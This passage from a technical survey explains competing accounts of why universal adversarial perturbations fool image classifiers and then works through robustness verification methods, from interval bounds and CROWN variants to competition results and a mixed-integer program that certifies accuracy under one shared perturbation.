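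With many classes, the attack can avoid most of the sign conflicts by pushing nearly all inputs towards the same few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows within each group led to one label. They had not designed the search to favour these labels, and they suggest that the labels occupy large regions of the input space.

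### Boundaries that curve towards the inputs

A year later the same group argued that shared normals were only part of the explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, first worked out what flat boundaries imply. Measure lengths so that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary, and suppose that all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then for any q between 0 and 1 there is a vector v no longer than

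√(e·m) / q, with e ≈ 2.718,

such that v or −v changes the prediction on at least a fraction 1 − q of the images. To fool 85% of them, the bound is 110 for m = 100 and 348 for m = 1,000. Deep networks typically have an m above the number of classes, which for ImageNet means above 1,000. On this scale the real perturbation for CaffeNet had a length of about 40, and random noise needs nearly 400. A flat boundary doesn't forbid a vector of length 40, but the theorem comes nowhere near predicting one. It also needs the freedom to choose between v and −v for each image, which a universal perturbation does not have.

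Their second model lets the boundary bend. Consider the plane through an image, its nearest boundary point and some direction v at right angles to the line between those two points. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, a step along v never reaches it. If the boundary curves around the image, so that the image's region lies inside a circle of radius R that touches the boundary at the nearest point, a step along v leaves the region after a distance of at most

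√(2R − 1).

For R = 800 this is 40, so even a gentle curve is enough. A step along −v works just as well. When the boundary bends towards the image like this, its curvature along v is positive.

The theorem for curved boundaries assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which most directions have a curvature of at least κ, and it needs the same subspace to work for almost every image. There is then a single vector, no longer than

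1/√κ + (1/κ)·√(2·ln(2/q)/m),

that changes the prediction on at least a fraction 1 − q − β of the images, where β is the fraction of directions in the subspace that may lack the curvature. The second term covers vectors that happen to point slightly away from an image's boundary, which matters less as m grows. The proof averages over random vectors in the subspace. It therefore also predicts that most vectors drawn from the subspace will work, with no optimisation at all.

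They tested this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the matrix of second derivatives along the decision boundary at the points nearest to 100 training images, averaged the 100 matrices, and kept the directions of greatest positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of unseen images. Random noise must be five times as long to fool most of them. The original search algorithm did about as well, but it needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did clearly worse. LeNet's leading curved directions were also close to those of a second network, which would help explain why universal perturbations transfer.

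The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature means how it bends across many pieces, not the second derivative at a point. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, so curvature alone does not make a boundary easier to attack. In trained networks, however, the boundary tends to curve in the same directions in which the network is vulnerable.

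### Patterns that early layers amplify

Another account needs neither labels nor a boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the δ that most disturbs one hidden layer. The Jacobian J(x) of that layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels, so a small δ changes the outputs by about J(x)·δ. They maximised

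Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)·δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖∞ = ε

over a batch of images, usually with q = 10, which gives most weight to the largest changes. With Euclidean lengths throughout, the answer would be the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another.

To find it, the algorithm multiplies a trial vector by the stacked matrix, raises each entry of the result to a power, multiplies by the transpose and repeats. Under an L-infinity limit, each round ends by replacing every entry of the vector with its sign, as in the linear case above. The stacked matrix for 64 images would take up about 30 terabytes, so the program computes the products without storing the matrix.

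A perturbation computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and one computed from 16 images fooled it on 56%. Perturbations computed from layers close to the input worked best. They look like dense edges and resemble the images that most strongly activate the edge detectors in another network. If most networks begin by detecting edges, an edge-like perturbation should fool many of them. Consistent with this, the perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for the one computed on VGG-16 itself.

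However, the size of the disturbance is a poor predictor of the fooling rate. Among the VGG-19 layers compared, the one with the smallest singular value, 785, gave the highest fooling rate, while a layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52%. These values are hard to compare because layers differ in scale. The account also leaves out how later layers process the disturbance. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that change only a limited number of pixels.

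### The perturbation as a feature and the image as noise

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran a network on an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, recording all the class scores each time. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlate with those for each part.

The researchers first checked their method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the sum's. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to an image, the scores for the sum followed the perturbation's scores and had almost no correlation with the image's. With a perturbation tailored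 to one image, the scores for the sum had little to do with the perturbation's own scores, and the image kept much of its influence. So the tailored perturbation works only together with its image, while the universal one already contains a pattern that the network classifies as a sea lion.

If images are just background noise, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs made GoogLeNet classify 59.9% of test images as the target class, averaged over eight target classes. Perturbations computed from three unrelated collections, one of them of scenery and interiors, achieved between 58.9% and 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so a realistic background helps somewhat.

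### Telling the accounts apart

All of these accounts predict that a few images are enough to compute δ and that δ also works on new images, so neither finding helps us choose between them. Their predictions differ on what happens when the attacker reverses the sign of δ and on how the network classifies δ by itself.

| account | what the inputs share | effect of −δ | network's output for δ alone |
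|---|---|---|---|
| curvature | directions in which the boundary bends towards them | about as harmful as δ | no prediction |
| Jacobian | pixel patterns that early layers amplify | disturbs the layer as much as δ | no prediction |
| dominant feature | a network that responds to the same pattern in any image | no reason to produce the target class | the target class |

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) moved images along the most positively curved directions and plotted the class scores. Each direction was associated with one class, and larger steps sent more images into that class whether the steps were positive or negative. This symmetry favours curvature as the explanation. But the score curves had nearly the same shape for every image and differed mainly in height, so a given step added roughly the same amount to the score whatever the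 image showed, as one would expect of a feature. On CIFAR-10, adding mild diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer changed the network's classification to "frog".

Jetley and colleagues conclude that the curved directions are the features the network uses to classify ordinary images. When they kept only the images' components along the most curved directions, a relatively small number of directions was often enough for the network to make its usual decisions. The flattest directions contributed little. Stacking tailored perturbations and taking the singular vectors gave much the same result, which links curvature back to the matrix of normals. On this view, the curvature and feature accounts describe the same directions.

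Removing features that a network uses to classify images lowers its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank AlexNet's input images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which discards fine detail. The share of images fooled by tailored perturbations computed without this step fell from 100% to 41.65%, but accuracy also fell, from 57.75% to 48.10%. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised the fooling rate to 88.30%.

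Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) further support the feature explanation in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They cut universal perturbations into patches and found that the most effective patches were those in which a person could recognise the target class, such as a bird. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while perturbations tailored to a single image did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels. Neither the curvature theorem nor the Jacobian method obviously explains why the most effective patches would resemble the target class.

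Another of their experiments shows a limit of the feature account. They added perturbations aimed at random classes to images, relabelled each image with its target class, and trained new networks on the result, so only the perturbations linked the images to their labels. On ordinary test images from ten classes, networks trained with perturbations tailored to single images reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained with universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Accuracy was 57.4% when each perturbation had to work on eight images, and 21.8% when it had to work on 32. Universal perturbations evidently contain only part of what networks use to classify. One plausible reason is that many useful patterns work only in combination with particular images, and a fixed δ can't include those.

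### Newer evidence

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how strongly the perturbation dominates the activations at each layer. They converted each layer's activations into a probability distribution and computed its entropy, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the entropy of perturbed images was much lower, close to that of the perturbation alone. They then fine-tuned seven networks to classify low-entropy versions of clean images correctly, without computing any universal perturbation. The average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. This drop is better evidence than the entropy comparison that the perturbation's dominance causes the misclassifications, although training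 on perturbed images of any kind tends to help somewhat.

The same result suggests how the Jacobian account fits in. A δ can enter through the early layers, where the strongest amplification was found to do the most damage, and take over the prediction only later. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, gives one reason why a network would respond to the same pattern in every image. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that an attack changes each input feature in proportion to how far its stored direction points across the class boundary. Where those directions depend on the weights and not on the image, the same change should harm many inputs.

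The newest measurements of curvature are mixed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, corrected the earlier method of computing curvature and applied it to CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary curved more strongly in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made it flatter. Both findings agree with the 2017 account. But in ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature near the inputs tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from them on average. Every boundary point had curvature of both signs, so images could still share a few directions of positive curvature, but Paiton and colleagues did not test this because they built a separate subspace for each image.

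*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven directions, out of 784, whose removal eliminates about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. These directions depend on which ReLUs are active for the particular input, so the result explains why a tailored attack needs few directions, but not why inputs share them. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) provides better evidence for sharing, because small subspaces computed with one model and one dataset remained useful for attacking other models and datasets. The suggested cause is that models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features, much as Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed for edges.

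In vision-language models, amplification may be only part of the mechanism. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) found in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* that attacks tend to push a layer's input towards the directions that the layer suppresses most, which removes information about the image. Making this an explicit goal of the attack strengthened it considerably on Qwen2.5-VL, but by at most about 3% on Gemma 3. They attacked each image separately, and nobody has shown that one shared δ has the same effect.

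### When the harmful directions conflict

To rule out a common perturbation, a defender needs inputs whose harmful directions conflict, such as 3 and −3 in the running example. Their margins sum to at least 0.4 for every δ, and a relational verifier can use this kind of bound to prove that no single δ fools both inputs.

Variety among the labels makes conflict more likely. If a set contains a correctly classified input from every class, the earlier argument about scores shows that a linear classifier has no common perturbation on that set, however large the budget. A deep network offers no such guarantee, and curvature is one reason. Take two inputs with margins

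m₁ = 1 + δ₁ − 4δ₂² and m₂ = 1 − δ₁ − 4δ₂².

Both δ = (0, 0.5) and δ = (0, −0.5) reduce both margins to zero, even though their gradients at δ = 0 are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are exactly opposed. A linear approximation at δ = 0 would wrongly rule out a common perturbation at any budget. Opposed gradients at the original inputs therefore don't prove that no common perturbation exists, and the verifier needs a lower bound on each margin that holds for every δ within the budget.

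## Certifying each input on its own

If a verifier that checks one input at a time proves an input safe from every perturbation δ within the budget, the input is also safe from any shared δ within that budget. It therefore counts as correct, and later steps can ignore it.

Suppose individual proofs cover every input except those in a set I, which has |I| members. Then

k-UAP accuracy = (1/k) · [ k − |I| + min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (the number of i in I with mᵢ(xᵢ + δ) > 0) ].

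The equation is exact because the certified inputs add the same amount to the count for every δ. Certifying them also gives no information about the other inputs. In the running example, the network is right on the input 10 whatever δ is, so that fact rules out no δ for 3 or −3. Banerjee and Singh prove that their relational verifier loses no precision when it sets certified inputs aside. This also saves a great deal of work. A set of 50 inputs has about 10¹⁵ non-empty subsets that might have a common perturbation. If individual proofs cover 40 of the inputs, the other 10 have only 1,023 such subsets.

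### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound for every number the network computes. It starts from the input, where each coordinate lies within ε of its original value. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of each number with a positive weight and the upper bound of each number with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). One pass through the layers gives a lower bound on the margin.

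In the running example, with ε = 1, perturbing the input 10 gives a value between 9 and 11. The first ReLU then outputs between 6.5 and 8.5 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is at least 2·6.5 − 0.8 = 12.2 and the input is certified. For the input 3, the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 1.5, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.8 and the input is not certified. By symmetry, the same is true of −3.

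These bounds happen to be exact. In larger networks intervals are usually loose, because they ignore the fact that all the numbers depend on the same perturbed input. A second small margin shows the problem:

h(δ) = ReLU(δ + 0.5) − ReLU(δ) + 0.1, for δ between −1 and 1.

The first ReLU always receives the larger input, so h is never below 0.1. Interval bounds put the first ReLU's output between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. That bound combines the first ReLU's lowest output, which requires δ ≤ −0.5, with the second's highest, which requires δ = 1.

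### Linear bounds passed backward: CROWN

A method called CROWN keeps track of δ by bounding the margin from below with a linear function a·δ + b. If the number z entering a ReLU cannot change sign within the budget, the ReLU is called stable, and its output is simply z or 0. An unstable ReLU, whose z can range from some l < 0 to some u > 0, has a kink in that range. Two straight lines enclose it:

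α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the kink. CROWN then works from the output back to the input:

1. Write the margin against one wrong class as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. The result can only lie below the margin.
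3. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute these sums and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left.

This method has an advantage over interval bounds because terms can cancel in step 3, before the verifier takes any minimum. The verifier needs l and u for each ReLU in advance. It can take them from interval bounds or, with more computation, run the same backward procedure from each hidden ReLU.

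What remains is to minimise a·δ + b over the budget. The budget limits each coordinate separately, so the worst δ is the one already described for linear margins, with −ε wherever a is positive and ε wherever it is negative. Each term aⱼδⱼ then equals −ε·|aⱼ|, and adding them up gives

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (a·δ + b) = b − ε·Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

For example, if a = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 1 and ε = 0.2, the minimum is 1 − 0.2·3.5 = 0.3. The input is certified if the minimum is positive for every wrong class.

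CROWN fixes each slope α in advance. A common rule is to use 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. In h, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so its slope is 1. The second ReLU has a negative weight and gets the upper line 0.5·(δ + 1). Together they give

h(δ) ≥ (δ + 0.5) − 0.5·(δ + 1) + 0.1 = 0.5δ + 0.1,

which has a minimum of −0.4. This improves on −0.9 but doesn't certify anything. For the input 3 in the running example, the same rule gives the linear bound 2·(0.5 + δ) − 0.8 = 0.2 + 2δ. Its minimum is −1.8, which is worse than the interval bound.

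### Adjustable slopes: α-CROWN

Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the highest one. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent on

b(α) − ε·Σⱼ |aⱼ(α)|,

where α now stands for the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs. Without the closed-form minimum, every step of the search would contain a second search over δ. The ascent does not have to reach the best slopes, because stopping early only gives a lower bound than necessary.

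For h, a slope of α on the first ReLU gives the linear bound (α − 0.5)·δ + 0.5α − 0.4. Its minimum is 0.5α − 0.4 − |α − 0.5|. This minimum is highest at α = 0.5, where it equals −0.15.

For the input 3, the linear bound is 2α·(0.5 + δ) − 0.8, with a minimum of −0.8 − α. The best slope is therefore 0, which makes the bound the constant −0.8. The same happens at −3. Neither bound can be improved, since the margin at 3 falls to −0.8 when δ = −0.5. But the constant doesn't show which perturbations lower the margin. It is −0.8 even at δ = 1, where the margin at 3 is 2.2. This doesn't affect an individual verifier, because it only uses the minimum.

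### Splitting by sign: α,β-CROWN

The bound remains somewhat loose whatever slopes are chosen. Branch and bound removes this looseness by splitting the problem into two cases, one where an unstable ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, and the lower of the two bounds holds for the whole problem.

Splitting on the second ReLU makes the lower bound on h exact. If δ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and a lower bound of slope 0 on the first gives h(δ) ≥ 0.1. If δ ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs δ, and a lower bound of slope 1 on the first gives h(δ) ≥ (δ + 0.5) − δ + 0.1 = 0.6. So h is at least 0.1 everywhere, which is its true minimum.

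Here each case's linear bound was good enough over the whole budget. Often it is too loose, because the closed-form minimum covers every δ within the budget, including those that belong to the other case. α,β-CROWN corrects for this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. When z ≥ 0, it subtracts β·z from the linear bound, which remains a valid lower bound on the margin because β·z is never negative. When z ≤ 0, it adds β·z, which is never positive, so the bound again remains valid. Gradient ascent then adjusts the multipliers along with the slopes.

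For the input 3, z = 0.5 + δ. When z ≥ 0, the margin is 0.2 + 2δ, and the closed form gives −1.8 at δ = −1, where z is negative and the other case applies. Subtracting β·(0.5 + δ) from the margin leaves (2 − β)·δ + 0.2 − 0.5β. At β = 2, the δ term disappears and the bound is −0.8. When z ≤ 0, the margin is always −0.8, so the split confirms that −0.8 is the worst margin.

| method | lower bound on h | lower bound at 3 | lower bound at 10 |
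|---|---|---|---|
| interval bounds | −0.9 | −0.8 | 12.2 |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | −0.4 | −1.8 | 12.2 |
| α-CROWN | −0.15 | −0.8 | 12.2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0.1 | −0.8 | 12.2 |
| true minimum | 0.1 | −0.8 | 12.2 |

Splitting on n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. α,β-CROWN therefore splits on a few promising ReLUs and keeps the enclosing lines for the rest. It is complete for single inputs, but it may reach its time limit without an answer.

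Suresh and colleagues measured what each refinement adds. They tested ten sets of 50 correctly classified images, with up to 50 minutes per set, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of images certified for five of their nine networks. The last column includes the two refinements before it.

| images and training | ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 62.2 |
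| CIFAR-10, for certification (DiffAI) | 5/255 | 44.4 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, for certification (SABR) | 2/255 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| digits, ordinary | 0.07 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 83.6 |
| digits, for certification (SABR) | 0.15 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 50.4 |

Across all nine, adjustable slopes added 0.6 to 12.8 percentage points, and splitting added another 3.2 to 31.4. Even the figures in the last column can be well below what is provable. On the network in the bottom row, GCP-CROWN, which adds further linear constraints called cutting planes, certified 60.2% in the same time.

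### Two reasons for the shortfall

In the running example, every method above certifies only the input 10, so the certified accuracy is 1/3 against a true k-UAP accuracy of 2/3. In general the shortfall has two parts:

true k-UAP accuracy − certified accuracy = (true k-UAP accuracy − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy),

where robust accuracy is the accuracy under tailored perturbations. The first part comes from letting each input have its own δ. The second comes from loose relaxations or from running out of time. In the running example the robust accuracy is 1/3, so the second part is zero. Neither a tighter relaxation nor a longer run would help.

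For real networks, complete verification of a large test set gives limits on both parts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The table shows results for two CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The "fooled" row is calculated from the other three, assuming that every time-out was on an image the network classified correctly before perturbation.

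| share of test images | standard network | wider network |
|---|---|---|
| classified correctly without a perturbation | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| certified | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| no answer in time | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| correct at first, but fooled by a tailored δ | 10.92% | 10.76% |

For the standard network, a better individual verifier could add at most 6.58 points to the certified accuracy. No individual verifier can certify the 10.92%, and only a proof that uses the shared δ could recover some of them. The time-outs also make it unclear which network is more robust, since robust accuracy could be from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one.

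For the k-UAP problem, this suggests computing the fast bounds first, then attacking each input they don't certify with its own perturbation. If the attack fools the network on an input, that input can go straight to a relational verifier, since splitting can't certify it individually. Splitting is worth trying on the other uncertified inputs.

### What individual verifiers can handle now

The annual competition is the best public measure of what they can do. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines, most with a single graphics processor. A question counts as solved if a tool proves the property or produces a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

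Many of those questions concern networks with only a few inputs, such as aircraft controllers. Image classifiers are harder. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of image questions:

| networks | parameters | average time limit | proved | refuted | unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
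| two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| six networks trained for certification | not given | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools would do better on a random sample, so these figures are not certified accuracies. The organisers of the first three sets removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust, and the fourth set deliberately includes many images that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

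A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers contain products and exponentials, which are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large, and four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. But those properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, and changing only a few pixels leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. In 2024, Banerjee and Singh wrote that deterministic verifiers do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, as did Suresh and colleagues. The VGG-16 results show that this is no longer true of every property, but they fall far short of certifying accuracy on ordinary photographs when every pixel can change.

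A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this result needs caution. Under the competition's rules, a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers of this set had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, which probably made counterexamples harder to find. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127.

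The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 121. On sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, it proved 161, while α,β-CROWN proved 418. So bounds without splitting can prove nearly as many properties as α,β-CROWN on some networks, but a network's small size doesn't guarantee this.

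### Relaxations that link pairs of neurons

The enclosing lines bound each ReLU separately, so they don't capture how the outputs of different ReLUs limit one another. A semidefinite relaxation keeps some of this information. It replaces every product of two neurons' values with a separate unknown, arranges these unknowns in a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, because a matrix of actual products never has any. The resulting bounds are often much tighter than linear ones, but the number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons.

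*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) describes a relaxation that adds unknowns only for selected pairs of neurons. For each pair p and q, it requires the square of the unknown for pq to be at most the unknown for p² times the unknown for q². Given the same linear constraints and neuron ranges, its bound is at least as tight as the linear relaxation's and no tighter than the semidefinite relaxation's. On networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the verifier certified more inputs than a linear relaxation and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. On a fully connected digit network, it was also orders of magnitude faster than a semidefinite verifier.

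Much of the time saved in this line of work comes from running slow methods less often. On the fully connected digit network, Maleki and colleagues matched the semidefinite verifier's certified accuracy in up to 86.3% less time by applying tight relaxations only to the wrong classes that faster ones could not exclude. *Cascading Robustness Verification* applies the same idea to whole inputs. In one digit experiment, a semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of inputs in 156 minutes. Running a linear relaxation first and the semidefinite verifier on the rest certified 36% in 72 minutes. The combination certified more inputs because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, including on inputs that the linear method could certify.

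Semidefinite verifiers usually solve a separate problem for each wrong class, which for ImageNet means 999 problems per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replace these with a single problem. They add a yes-or-no variable for each wrong class, require exactly one of them to be "yes", and minimise the correct class's score minus the selected class's score. The exact minimum is the worst margin over all wrong classes. They then relax the problem and remove the stable neurons to make the matrix smaller. Semidefinite relaxations still loosen as layers are added.

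### Verifying inputs in batches

All these methods verify each input from scratch, although some of the k inputs in a k-UAP problem may pass through the network in similar ways. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces BaVerLy, a complete verifier that uses this similarity. It groups inputs from the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs, in batches of at most four or eight. It computes bounds for each input separately up to some middle layer, then uses a mixed-integer program to check whether values within any of the inputs' bounds at that layer could lead to a wrong class. If none could, BaVerLy certifies the whole batch at once. Otherwise, the solver identifies one suspect input, which BaVerLy checks alone while the others continue together.

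A larger batch makes more ReLUs unstable, which slows the solver. BaVerLy therefore tries different batch sizes as it runs and learns which one resolves the most inputs per second.

On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one. The largest gain was on a digit network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.8. With 100 images from mixed classes, the speedup was between 1.4 and 2.6. The tested networks have 500 to 7,144 ReLUs, and the baseline is MIPVerify, the 2019 mixed-integer verifier on which BaVerLy is built. The speedups are therefore weak evidence of how BaVerLy would compare with the competition's leading tools.

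The inputs in a batch share part of the proof, but they do not share δ, so BaVerLy is still an individual verifier.

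## Requiring all inputs to share the perturbation

An individual verifier bounds each margin from below by a linear function of δ, then keeps only its minimum over the budget. That minimum doesn't identify the harmful δ, so it can't be used to detect when two inputs need different perturbations. Zeng and colleagues proposed keeping the linear functions and minimising over δ once, for all k inputs together. Banerjee and Singh call this the I/O formulation. It connects the k executions at the network's inputs and outputs, but not in its hidden layers.

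### Bounds that keep δ

For each input i and each wrong class j, the verifier computes a vector aᵢⱼ and a number bᵢⱼ such that

(correct class's score − class j's score, on xᵢ + δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ, for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Any method that passes linear bounds backward through the network, such as CROWN, can supply these bounds. Zeng and colleagues use auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that does this for many kinds of network. They treat xᵢ as a constant and δ as the only variable, whereas individual verifiers usually write the bound as a function of the whole perturbed input xᵢ + δ, which differs for every i. For a single input, this change only moves a constant into bᵢⱼ, but it makes all the bounds functions of the same vector. With 100 images of digits and ten classes, there are 900 such bounds, each with one coefficient for each of the 784 pixels.

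### Ruling out a common perturbation

Suppose first that there are only two classes, so each input has one wrong class and one bound aᵢ·δ + bᵢ. To test whether a subset S of the inputs has a common perturbation, Banerjee and Singh solve a linear program:

minimise t subject to aᵢ·δ + bᵢ ≤ t for every i in S, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For any δ, the smallest t that satisfies the constraints is the largest of the bounds at that δ. The solver therefore minimizes the largest bound over δ. If the optimum t* is positive, then for every δ at least one bound is positive, and the corresponding input in S keeps a positive margin. Banerjee and Singh also accept t* = 0, because they count a tie as correct.

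In the running example, the inputs 3 and −3 each have one unstable ReLU. With a slope of 1 for its lower line, the bounds are

2δ + 0.2 for the input 3, and −2δ + 0.2 for the input −3.

Their average is 0.2 for every δ, so the larger of the two is never below 0.2. Both equal 0.2 at δ = 0, so t* = 0.2 and no single δ fools the network on both inputs. Individual bounds already certify the input 10, so this proves the exact worst-case accuracy of 2/3.

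A slope of 0 is better for an individual verifier because it raises the lowest value of each bound from −1.8 to −0.8. But it also makes both bounds constant at −0.8, so t* is −0.8, the proof fails, and the certified accuracy drops back to 1/3.

| slope for the unstable ReLUs | bound at 3 | bound at −3 | lowest value of each bound | t* | accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2δ + 0.2 | −2δ + 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
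| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1/3 |

So the slopes that work best for certifying each input separately can be the worst for the shared problem. Here, CROWN's fixed rule happens to give a slope of 1, while α-CROWN gives 0.

Banerjee and Singh prove that whenever a given set of linear bounds is enough to show that every δ leaves at least one input correctly classified, the linear program shows it. If the proof fails, the solver returns a δ at which no bound is positive. Running the network on the perturbed inputs then shows whether this δ makes it misclassify all of them or the proof failed only because the bounds were loose. With a slope of 0 in the running example, the solver could return any δ, including δ = 0, where the network classifies both inputs correctly.

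With more than two classes, a single linear program is not enough. The network is wrong on an input if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, and that class can differ from input to input. The verifier would have to solve one program for each way of choosing a wrong class for every input, and find a positive optimum each time. With ten classes, that means 81 programs for two inputs and 59,049 for five.

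### Counting the inputs that survive

To bound the accuracy on all k inputs, Zeng and colleagues put the choice of classes and the counting into one mixed-integer linear program. It has two kinds of yes/no variable, each equal to 0 or 1. The variable qᵢ is 1 if the bounds show that input i is still correct. The variable sᵢⱼ is 1 if class j is the hardest wrong class for input i, meaning the one with the lowest bound at the current δ. The program minimises

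(1/k) · Σᵢ qᵢ

over δ and the yes/no variables, with τ a large constant, under these constraints:

1. Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1 for every input i.
2. (aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ)·sᵢⱼ − τ·(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ aᵢₗ·δ + bᵢₗ for every input i and every two wrong classes j and l.
3. −τ·(1 − qᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ)·sᵢⱼ ≤ τ·qᵢ for every input i.
4. ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first constraint selects exactly one wrong class for each input. The second ensures that that class is the hardest. If sᵢⱼ = 1, the τ term disappears, and the constraint requires class j's bound to be no higher than any other class's. If sᵢⱼ = 0, the left side is −τ, which is so low that the constraint has no effect.

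Because only the selected class has sᵢⱼ = 1, the sum in the third constraint is the bound for the hardest class. If that bound is positive, qᵢ must be 1, because qᵢ = 0 would make the right side 0, and the input counts as correct. If the bound is negative, qᵢ must be 0, and the input counts as wrong. If it is exactly zero, both values are allowed and minimising sets qᵢ to 0, which matches the rule that a tie is an error.

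The result is a valid certificate because the bounds lie below the true margins. At any δ, every input with qᵢ = 1 is classified correctly, so the count never exceeds the number of correct predictions. The count can be lower, because an input with a negative bound may still have a positive margin. The certified accuracy also can't fall below what an individual verifier proves with the same bounds, since an input whose bounds are positive at every δ always has qᵢ = 1.

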